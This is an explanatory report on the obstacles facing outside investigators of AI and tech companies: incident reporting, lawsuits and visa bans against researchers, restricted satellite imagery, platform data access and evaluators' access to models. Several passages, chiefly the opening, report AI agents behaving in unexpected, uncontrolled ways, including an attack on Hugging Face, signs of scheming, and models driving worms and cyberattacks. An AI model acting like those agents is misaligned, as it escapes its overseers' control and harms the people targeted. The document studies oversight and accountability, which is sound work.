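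By late September, OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models for the second time since July. OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behavior, according to an Axios report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. The observatory's total in August was 1,664. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because the companies may have included trivial episodes and many from their own tests. Still, the difference suggests that little of what agents do appears on X.

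*Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that AI developers quickly locked down their systems after the summer, but that the ability to detect a loss of control fell behind.

Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI for information about the Hugging Face attack. He and 14 other attorneys general also asked the company to preserve its documents. PBS reports that OpenAI described the agents' actions as "unexpected". A subpoena can force a company to hand over internal logs that no outside investigator could obtain, but the public may not see them for a long time, if ever.

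Regular reporting would be faster. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the type, while California's SB 53 keeps the reports it requires confidential. The observatory's researchers want governments to require AI companies to monitor and report serious losses of control. They also want governments to have emergency powers to restrict an AI service temporarily. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, treats the standard for disclosure as an open question.

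A reporting duty works only if the company notices the incident. In the Hugging Face incident, the victim raised the alarm, and the public first learned about the wiki from the press. A regulator that also accepted reports from victims and researchers could check them against the companies' reports, much as the IAEA compares a country's declarations with satellite images and scientific papers.

Reports from large developers would also miss agents that run on downloaded models. In a memo responding to new regulation in New York, Matias and Zhang call for independent incident reporting partly for this reason. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that publicly available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. If someone runs such a model on their own computer, its developer may have no logs to search, so the first report will probably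 have to come from a victim or an outsider.

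## Legal risks for investigators

Publishing an accurate finding can get an investigator sued, subpoenaed or barred from a country. Collecting the evidence can also break the law, whatever it shows. Some of the best-documented cases involve people who studied social media rather than AI, but who used similar methods and faced some of the same companies.

### Companies that go to court

In July 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), the group that later counted Grok's sexualized images, over its reports on hate speech. CCDH had collected posts by scraping (copying public pages with software), which X's terms of service prohibit. X also alleged that CCDH had used another nonprofit's login to reach X data on Brandwatch, a social media analytics tool. X claimed that the reports had driven away advertisers, and it asked for tens of millions of dollars, according to Communications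 Litigation Today's *Dismissal of X's Suit 'Huge Win' for Holding Social Media Accountable* (2024).

Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case on 25 March 2024, relying mainly on California's law against strategic lawsuits against public participation (SLAPPs), which lets defendants get weak claims over speech on public issues dismissed early. He wrote that the case was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech" (Eric Goldman's blog, *Court Says Twitter Misused Litigation to Punish Defendants for Their Speech*, 2024). X had not sued for defamation, which would have required it to show that the reports were false. In Breyer's view, X wanted "to have it both ways" by avoiding that burden while seeking damages for harm to its reputation (Courthouse News, *Judge dumps X data scraping suit against hate speech monitor*).

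The ruling leaves open whether everything CCDH allegedly did was legal. Breyer dismissed the computer misuse claim because X had not adequately alleged a loss, according to the text of the order in HackerNoon's *Court Strikes Breach of Contract Claims by Musk-Led X*. So he did not have to decide whether an investigator may use a borrowed login.

X appealed, arguing that its claims were about data security, not speech, as MediaPost's *Hate Speech Researchers Fight Musk Bid To Revive Suit* reports. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 30 September 2026, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate* lists it as awaiting a decision. The judges seemed skeptical, and one doubted that the nonprofits could be liable for publishing true information, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims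 Against Anti-Hate Group*.

X has done better against Media Matters, a left-leaning watchdog that published screenshots of big companies' ads next to pro-Nazi posts in November 2023. X sued it in a federal court in Texas, which let the case proceed in 2024. One likely reason is that the appeals court that covers Texas has held that the state's anti-SLAPP law does not apply in federal court. In November 2024 X changed its terms to send disputes with users to courts in Texas, so the next investigator it sues over scraping may not have the defense that worked for CCDH.

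X also sued Media Matters in Ireland and Singapore. A California judge blocked those suits, but in December 2025 the Ninth Circuit lifted the order because Media Matters had waited too long to ask for it (Varona, 2025, *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules*). Media Matters had spent about $15 million on legal fees by July 2025, according to The New York Times, and had already laid off staff. In April 2026 the Texas court ordered it to give X its employee lists and information about its editorial process (Brewer, 2026, *Judge Orders Media Matters To Give X Its Employee Lists*), and winning at trial would not undo the legal spending, the layoffs or any disclosure to X.

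In a US civil case, lawyers can demand documents from people and groups outside the lawsuit without first asking a judge, though recipients can ask a judge to cancel or narrow the demand. OpenAI used this power in 2025 while defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk over its move away from nonprofit control. NBC News reported in October that the company had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it. One was the Midas Project, which later accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said OpenAI had asked for the group's communications about the restructuring with journalists, congressional offices and former employees, among others.

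Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that several groups had started opposing the restructuring at about the same time, and that one of them, Encode, had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case. OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was funding or coordinating them. That was a fair question to ask Encode, which denied taking his money. Musk's possible involvement is a weaker justification for the subpoena to the Midas Project, which had no part in the lawsuit, and it hardly explains why OpenAI needed to know which journalists the group had talked to. Johnston later said that insurers had refused to cover his organization, and that the subpoena seemed to be a reason.

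### Governments that object to the research

In May 2025 the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, announced visa restrictions on foreigners he considered responsible for censoring Americans. On 23 December he barred five people from the country. One was Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner. The others led organizations that studied online hate and disinformation or helped victims of online abuse: Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, and two leaders of the German nonprofit HateAid.

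Ahmed, who is British, had the most to lose because he is a permanent resident living in Washington, and his wife and child are US citizens. Rubio had declared him deportable four days earlier. US law normally protects noncitizens from deportation for speech that would be lawful in the United States, but the secretary of state can override this protection by personally determining that someone's presence compromises a compelling foreign policy interest. On Christmas Day, a judge temporarily barred the government from detaining Ahmed.

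The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *We will not be silenced* (2026) describes the measures against Ahmed as retaliation and cites the group's estimate of Grok images. But Rubio acted in December, before the estimate came out in January, so the estimate cannot have been the original reason for the measures.

Two federal courts then reached very different results. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which has about 500 members in 47 countries, sued over the policy itself. According to Law360's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio et al* (2026), the government replied that the coalition had suffered no injury and that the policy targeted people who help foreign governments censor Americans. On 14 July 2026 the court suspended the policy, finding that it probably violated the First Amendment by burdening speech because of its viewpoint.

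Judge Loretta Preska dismissed Ahmed's own case on 8 September. She wrote that he "very well may have valid causes of action" but that a recent appellate ruling left her without jurisdiction (Singh and Raymond, 2026, *US judge dismisses suit by British anti-disinformation activist against deporting him*). She kept the order against his detention in force for five business days so that he could appeal, and CCDH asked her to extend it. The July ruling had suspended the policy for researchers in general, but Preska's decision still made it possible to detain Ahmed, who heads one of the coalition's member organizations.

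The policy affected people Rubio had never named. According to the coalition's evidence, summarized in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026), some noncitizen members narrowed their research or stopped speaking in public, and a few planned to leave the country. The coalition had an interest in stressing such harm, but it also made a real sacrifice by suspending its in-person events in the United States.

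Media Matters also faced a demand from the Federal Trade Commission, which ordered it in May 2025 to hand over a wide range of records about its reporting and operations. A judge blocked the order as likely retaliation, and the commission withdrew it in a settlement announced on 4 May 2026, with each side paying its own costs, according to LexBlog.

US pressure has also reached events abroad. In October 2026 Canada, Lithuania and the EU's diplomatic service withdrew support from a disinformation conference in Vilnius that included a panel on American interference in other countries' information. France kept its support. According to press reports cited in *Briefing* (Mantzarlis, 2026), US embassies had been told to press for the withdrawals. Canada and the EU service said they withdrew because of how the organizers had framed some sessions.

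Russia has gone much further. It labeled Bellingcat a "foreign agent" in October 2021 and an "undesirable organization" in July 2022, so people in Russia who work with Bellingcat or fund it risk prosecution. In December 2022 it put Christo Grozev, then Bellingcat's lead Russia investigator, on its wanted list. British courts later convicted six Bulgarians who had spied for Russia. Grozev was one of their targets, and the leaders of the spy ring had discussed kidnapping or killing him. Unlike Ahmed, who could challenge the US government in its own courts, Grozev had no realistic prospect of a fair hearing in Russia.

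### Laws that ordinary methods can break

The rules differ between countries, and an investigator in one country can break another country's law by publishing there or copying data about its residents. The table leaves out many exceptions.

| Activity | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scraping public pages | A site's terms may be enforceable as a contract | Terms cannot override a copyright exception for noncommercial text and data analysis | Terms cannot override a copyright exception for text and data mining by research organizations |
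| Entering a computer system without permission | A crime; a private plaintiff usually has to show a loss of at least $5,000 | A crime; Parliament wrote no public-interest defense into the 1990 law | A crime, though countries may exempt minor cases |
| Using personal data | No general federal privacy law, but some strict state laws | Data protection law, with an exemption for public-interest journalism | Data protection law, with exemptions for journalism that vary by country |
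| Accusing the wrong person | Public figures have to prove that the publisher knew the claim was false or recklessly ignored the truth | The publisher has to prove the claim true or use another defense, such as public interest | Varies by country |
| Flying a drone | Federal flight rules, plus state laws on surveillance | Many heavier drones have to stay 150 meters from industrial areas | Similar distance rules, plus no-fly zones set by each country |
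| Possessing sexual images of children | A crime, with a narrow defense for one or two images promptly destroyed or reported | A crime, with a defense for people who have a legitimate reason | A crime, though countries may allow exceptions for purposes such as science |

**Scraping.** US courts have not settled how far a website's terms can restrict the copying of public posts. In May 2024, X lost a case against Bright Data, a company that sells scraped data, partly because X's contract claims conflicted with federal copyright law, according to Techdirt's *Musk’s ExTwitter Fumbles Copyright Law, Loses Data Scraping Lawsuit* (2024). That ruling does not bind other judges. Six months later, X introduced terms requiring anyone who views more than a million posts in a day to pay $15,000 per million. At that rate, an investigator who spent one day viewing all 4.4 million Grok images counted by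 The New York Times would owe about $66,000. The EU's Digital Services Act gives some researchers a right to publicly accessible data on large platforms.

**Computer misuse.** In 2021 the US Supreme Court held that people who are allowed to use a computer system do not break the main federal law on computer misuse merely by using the system for a forbidden purpose. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit found that scraping pages open to everyone probably does not break that law either. Getting past a login or another barrier is much riskier. The researchers who traced rogue AI agents could see some of the requests that the agents had sent to other people's servers. Repeating a request to find out whether it had worked might have been an offense, even if the researcher only wanted to warn the server's owner.

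**Personal data.** European data protection law applies even to information that people have posted publicly. *How Watchdogs are Silenced* (Poulson, 2023) describes how Bellingcat used FindClone, a Russian face-search service, to identify soldiers and suspected spies. Its researchers often found suspects in pictures posted by wives, friends or children. An exemption for journalism may cover such searches if the story is important enough, but the relatives had done nothing to attract an investigation. In Illinois, a company that collects face data without consent can owe damages to each person affected.

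**Defamation.** The New York Post settled a defamation suit over a wrong attribution after the Boston bombing, but defending a correct attribution can also be expensive. In 2021 Yevgeny Prigozhin, a Russian businessman, sued Bellingcat's founder, Eliot Higgins, in London over tweets linking him to the Wagner mercenary group. The case ended the next year after Prigozhin's lawyers withdrew, and he then admitted founding Wagner. Higgins was left with legal costs he estimated at about £70,000.

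**Drones.** Texas makes it an offense to photograph private property from a drone with the intent to conduct surveillance, and in 2023 a federal appeals court upheld the law against a challenge by journalists. A flight like Floodlight's over OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene could lead to charges. The law covers only unmanned aircraft, so volunteer pilots who take photographs from a plane, as some did of xAI's turbines in Memphis, would not break it.

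**Illegal images.** Someone who tests whether an image generator will produce sexual images of children may commit a serious crime if it does. Good intentions are not a general defense in US law. In Britain, generating such an image counts as making it, an offense with narrower defenses than possession. Researchers can study images that others have already posted, as CCDH and AI Forensics did with Grok, but saving a copy as evidence may also be illegal. As a result, testers tend to avoid the requests where working safeguards matter most.

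### What companies can fairly object to

Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, downloaded billions of faces and names from sites such as Facebook and sold police access to them. Several countries fined or banned the company. A platform that detects software copying millions of its pages cannot easily tell whether Clearview or a university is running the software, and it cannot get the data back afterwards. Even a careful research group can have its data leaked. The users whose posts the group copied did not agree to take part, and some may have since deleted those posts.

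Companies can also use privacy as an excuse to shut out researchers. In 2021 Facebook shut down the accounts of two New York University researchers who studied political ads with data that volunteers had donated. Facebook cited its privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, but a commission official replied that the settlement did not require closing the accounts. Facebook's dispute with the researchers led others to form the coalition that later sued Rubio.

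X reasonably complained that Media Matters had followed only extremists and big advertisers, then refreshed the page until ads appeared beside extremist posts. By X's count, fewer than 50 of 5.5 billion ad views that day involved the posts in the article. If so, Media Matters had shown that such pairings could happen but not that users often saw them. Reporters who write their own chatbot prompts face the same limitation. X's figures gave it good grounds to publish a reply, but much weaker grounds to sue in three countries.

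A rule that protected every investigator from every suit would go too far, because defamation law is one of the few remedies for small businesses and individuals who are wrongly accused. A large company can usually respond through its press office and lawyers, but a small reseller wrongly accused of smuggling chips may lose its bank account before anyone corrects the mistake, and a person wrongly named as the operator of a deepfake site could be in danger.

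### Shields and safe harbors

Most US states have anti-SLAPP laws, but there is no federal one. California's is among the strongest, and it usually makes the losing plaintiff pay the defendant's legal fees. EU countries had until May 2026 to adopt similar protections for civil cases with a cross-border element. The protections Parliament passed in 2023 for England and Wales cover only speech about economic crime. They might help someone who exposes a fraudulent chip dealer, but probably not someone who counts sexualized images.

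Reporters' privilege lets journalists refuse to name sources or hand over notes, within limits. Most US states recognize it in some form, but Congress has never passed a federal version. British law protects sources unless a court finds disclosure necessary for reasons such as national security or preventing crime. An EU law that took full effect in August 2025 restricts attempts to make journalists reveal their sources. Watchdog groups are less certain to be protected. According to the Cyberlaw Clinic (2024), Breyer treated CCDH's work as newsgathering when he applied the anti-SLAPP law. But many state privilege laws protect only people who work for the news media.

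Neither protection is designed for someone who tests an AI model in breach of its terms. In March 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed one in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, and more than 300 people signed an open letter supporting the idea. It has two parts:

- A legal safe harbor, in which a developer promises not to sue over good-faith research if the researcher follows rules on privacy and on disclosing flaws.
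- A technical safe harbor, in which the developer also promises not to suspend the researcher's account, with an independent body to help decide who qualifies or to hear appeals.

Account suspension is a more common threat than legal action, since a company can suspend an account in seconds without going to court. A tester's attempts to get forbidden output also look much like those of a user who wants to use it.

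Companies have adopted parts of this proposal. Several large developers had already promised not to sue people who report ordinary security flaws in good faith. After seeing an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its promise to some research on model vulnerabilities and to academic safety research. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programs for other companies, published a standard text that AI developers can adopt to authorize good-faith testing. These promises are voluntary, and a company can define "good faith" narrowly. They mostly cover testing a model. An outsider who photographs a data center or reads a safety framework does not need the developer's permission, and a promise about testing would not have protected the Midas Project from its subpoena.

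A developer also cannot waive criminal law. The US Justice Department has told prosecutors since 2022 not to charge good-faith security research as computer misuse, but that policy does not stop private lawsuits and does not clearly cover research into bias or harmful output. Only legislation can make it legal to test whether a model produces illegal images. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorized developers and child protection groups test whether models can produce sexual images of children. That could help an organization like the Internet Watch Foundation, but a reporter running the same tests alone would probably still be breaking the law.

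## Access to images, platforms and models

Even investigators who follow the law depend on whoever owns their data sources. Satellite companies, social media platforms and local governments can raise prices, delay data or stop supplying it. AI developers have never given the public access to their records of how people use their models.

### What a satellite image costs

High-resolution images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, according to FAS. Free images are either less sharp or older.

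| Source | Size of one pixel on the ground | How recent | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-2, an EU satellite program | 10 meters | Normally hours old, with a new pass every few days | Free |
| Google Earth | Often under 1 meter | Often months or years old | Free |
| Planet's daily images | About 3 meters | Normally hours old | Subscription |
| Airbus and Vantor | 30–50 cm at best | From an archive or taken to order | By area |

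Sentinel-2 images are free and sharp enough for a volunteer to check whether a data center exists and see when builders cleared the site or put on a roof. FAS recommends pixels of 50 cm or less for identifying the main parts of a data center. Epoch AI finds 30 cm helpful for counting the fans on each cooling unit, and its power estimates depend on those counts. Volunteers have to pay for images sharp enough to estimate power.

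### The Iran war and the missing images

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and a missile hit a girls' school in Minab, killing about 175 people. Reporters concluded from commercial satellite images and videos that the missile was probably American, which President Trump denied. A US military investigation later reached the same conclusion as the reporters, according to news reports cited in GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026).

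Many of the images came from Planet, which usually releases them within hours. On 6 March it began delaying new images of the Gulf states and nearby conflict zones by four days. Within a week it had lengthened the delay to two weeks and added Iran. On 4 April it said it would withhold images of the region indefinitely because the US government had asked all satellite image providers to do so (Shakil 2026, Reuters). The new policy also covered images taken since 9 March.

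Vantor, Planet's main American competitor, also restricted access, but said it was following its own policy and had received no explicit request. This difference may not matter much in practice. The US government is these companies' largest customer, as the OSINT analyst Ollie Ballinger points out in an article summarized in Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026).

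The government could have issued an order instead. American satellite operators need a federal license, which lets the government make them withhold images for national security, a power known as shutter control. CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026) reports that the government has never formally used it. Under a 2020 rule change, any such order must cover the smallest area and shortest period necessary, limits that a voluntary request presumably avoids.

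The government feared that Iran would use the images to choose targets. CJR found no evidence that Iran had used images from American companies, and Iran had satellite images of its own. According to a former head of the US Office of Space Commerce, Chinese and other foreign sellers soon offered images of the same places. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, thought a two-week delay was enough to solve the targeting problem. That seems right for troops and vehicles, because they move, and Iran could already find most buildings in prewar images.

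Investigators found some ways around the restrictions. The Washington Post took images that Iran had released of its strikes on American bases and compared them with older satellite images from Planet and free European ones. It counted 217 damaged or destroyed structures at 15 sites, far more than the US government had acknowledged. Iran had an interest in exaggerating the damage, so its images would have been weak evidence without this comparison.

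*250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране* (Кенер, 2026) reports that Planet restored access to about 250,000 images in early July. They showed almost 800 sites in Iran, and the BBC used some of them to assess damage around Bushehr and Isfahan, according to InternetUA's *Супутник показав ступінь пошкодження військових і ядерних об’єктів Ірану* (2026). The satellites had kept taking pictures throughout, so investigators didn't lose evidence, but a four-month delay is long when governments are disputing who hit which sites. By late November Planet had only partly restored access to images of the wider region.

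The March restrictions covered the Gulf states, including the United Arab Emirates, where FAS had checked Khazna's claims about its data center in Ajman. A two-week delay would hardly have affected that work, since construction takes months. An indefinite hold would have forced FAS to rely on other sellers or on free images. In its October *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options*, the image reseller Apollo Mapping wrote that companies had also refused to deliver sharp images of some places in Europe and North America, which it did not name. It added that the restricted zones had recently shrunk.

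The owners of free satellite images can also restrict access to them. In late October Bellingcat reported that since March, the EU had been publishing Sentinel images of Gaza City, the Israeli coast and part of the West Bank more than 24 hours late. A week later the EU admitted to "restrictive measures" but would not say where they applied, according to AFP's *L'UE restreint la diffusion de ses images satellitaires au Moyen-Orient* (2026). In July the EU had announced a similar delay for the Gulf of Oman at the request of the United States, then declared that decision void two weeks later.

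Earlier, Planet and Vantor, then called Maxar, limited images of Gaza after the war there began in 2023. In March 2025, when the US government paused intelligence aid to Ukraine, it also temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to commercial images the US had bought.

### Posts that used to be free

CrowdTangle, a tool owned by Meta, showed which public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram, and many newsrooms used it to trace rumors. Meta closed it on 14 August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election, and offered a replacement called the Meta Content Library. Academics and nonprofit researchers can apply to use the library, but most commercial newsrooms cannot.

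X had ended free bulk access the year before. Its new Pro plan cost $5,000 a month for up to a million posts, and plans for larger users started at about $42,000 a month. On the Pro plan, collecting the 3.4 million posts that the Loss of Control Observatory searched for signs of scheming AI would have taken four months and cost $20,000. A government-funded think tank can afford that, but a volunteer probably can't.

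The EU has tried to replace this goodwill with a legal right. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and it creates two kinds of access:

- **Public data.** Researchers, including those at nonprofits, can ask a platform directly for data that anyone can see on its site. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to protect the data.
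- **Nonpublic data.** Researchers must also belong to a research organization. They apply to a national regulator, which vets them and then asks the platform for the data.

In both cases, the research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content. A reporter at a commercial newspaper does not normally qualify for nonpublic data.

A university team could use the second kind of access to answer questions that the studies of Grok's images left open. It could ask X for users' prompts, the original photos and the images X had removed, then estimate how many pictures showed real people digitally undressed by strangers. X could object that sharing the data would expose trade secrets or weaken its security, and the regulator would have to rule on the objection.

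Applications for access opened on 29 October 2025, and regulators have 80 working days to decide whether to send a request to the platform. A team that applied on the first day might have waited until late February for that decision, more than a month after the surge in Grok images ended.

Researchers have also had trouble getting public data from platforms. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook, Instagram and TikTok had made applications so burdensome that researchers often got partial or unreliable data. In a final decision on 5 December, it found that X's terms barred eligible researchers from scraping public posts and that its application process created unnecessary obstacles. The Commission fined X €120 million, about €40 million of it for this breach. X is contesting the fine, so researchers may wait years to learn whether the decision will get them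 any data.

### Permits and confidentiality agreements

Local officials often sign nondisclosure agreements with data center developers. In 2025 Eric Bonds, a sociologist at the University of Mary Washington, found such agreements in 25 of the 31 Virginia localities he examined. Developers argue that without the agreements, competitors would learn their plans or land prices would rise. That is a fair reason for secrecy before a company has bought the land, but it is much weaker once residents have to comment on the permit.

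Such an agreement does not necessarily override public records law. Officials in Pima County, Arizona, would not say which company was behind Project Blue, a data center near Tucson. In July 2025 the news site Arizona Luminaria obtained a county memo that named Amazon Web Services.

Getting records can take much longer. The city of The Dalles, Oregon, went to court in 2021 to stop The Oregonian from learning how much water Google's data centers used, which the city called a trade secret. The city gave up after 13 months. The records showed that Google had used more than a quarter of the city's water.

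Epoch AI finds that many American local governments have searchable permit databases, but whether permits are online varies within the United States and even more between countries.

In the EU, operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power must report their energy and water use, but the rules keep the figures for individual sites confidential and make only totals public. An investigator may learn more about a data center in the US from a county air permit than about one in Europe from the EU's data center reporting system.

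### Why most misuse of AI is invisible

Investigators can buy satellite images of nearly everywhere, but not access to other people's conversations with an AI model. Different companies hold different parts of the record of how a model is used. Stein and Dunlop distinguish the hosts that make a model available, the companies that build applications on it, the users, and the people it affects. A job applicant rejected by a model may not know that the employer used AI.

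| How someone uses the model | Who may have a record | What outsiders might see |
|---|---|---|
| Private chat in the developer's app | The developer and the user | Shared transcripts, or the results of misuse |
| A business's own product or internal system | The business, and sometimes the host or developer | Complaints from customers or victims |
| Downloaded model on a private computer | Only the user | The results, such as an image or malicious software |
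| Model used only inside its developer | The developer | Company disclosures, leaks, or traces on other people's systems |

Some business customers arrange for the developer not to store their prompts. When a business uses a model through a cloud service such as Amazon Bedrock, the model's developer normally does not see the prompts. In either case, even a subpoena to the developer might produce very little.

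Outsiders can occasionally read conversations that were not meant to be public. In August 2025 Forbes reported that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 Grok conversations, because the share button created a public web page without making this clear to users. Some conversations included instructions for making drugs and bombs. Like the conversations that AI Forensics analyzed, these are a poor sample of private use, since a person planning a crime has good reason not to share a chat.

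Opening all chats to investigators would do more harm than the misuse it is meant to catch. Stein and Dunlop compare extensive monitoring of AI use to the much-criticized proposals to scan people's WhatsApp messages. They point to a less intrusive approach in Britain, where credit card companies give the national statistics office anonymized payment data. Similar data for AI could show which industries use a model, though probably not who is misusing it.

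### What developers report about misuse

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish threat reports on misuse they have found on their own systems. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since it began reporting in February 2024. The reports are the best public source on misuse in private chats, but they cannot be used to estimate how common that misuse is, because the developers choose which cases to include.

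Outside investigators can check the parts of a misuse case that are public. In August 2024 OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that it said were used to write articles for an Iranian influence operation. Microsoft had already described the operation's websites, which posed as American news outlets. Anyone could read the sites and see that the operation's social media posts attracted little attention, but only OpenAI could confirm that ChatGPT had written the text.

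Malicious software can provide stronger evidence. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described a program, spread by email, that used Qwen, a Chinese AI model hosted by Hugging Face, to write the commands it would run on a victim's computer. Google attributed the program to Russian military hackers that November. Investigators with a copy of the program could read the prompts in its code without access to anyone's chat records.

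In November 2025, Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organizations, and that AI had done 80–90% of the work. It did not name the targets or publish technical traces, such as the attackers' internet addresses, that other defenders could search for. Anthropic had good reason to protect the victims, but some security researchers objected that they could not test the claim. The 80–90% figure in particular depends on logs that only Anthropic has.

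### The access evaluators get

Developers let some outside organizations test models before release. These evaluators can learn things that no open-source investigator could, but the developer sets the terms.

When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI let METR read the model's reasoning, which ordinary users see only in summary, and answered questions about how it had trained the model. In return, METR signed a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report before publication. METR disclosed the approval requirement, but readers cannot tell whether OpenAI removed anything.

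Testers may also get little time with a model. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some testers only days, although one of them had had six months with GPT-4. A developer can decline to invite a critical evaluator back. METR reduces its dependence on developers by not taking payment from them for evaluations, though it accepts free access to their models.

An evaluator testing a model before release can find out whether it is able to help with a cyberattack, but does not get to read customers' chats to see whether anyone has used it for one, which is the question threat reports address.

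The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI would make access less dependent on personal invitation. Developers that sign the safety chapter promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models after release, and to publish their criteria for choosing evaluators. The code is voluntary, and the word "adequate" leaves developers much discretion over how many evaluators to admit.
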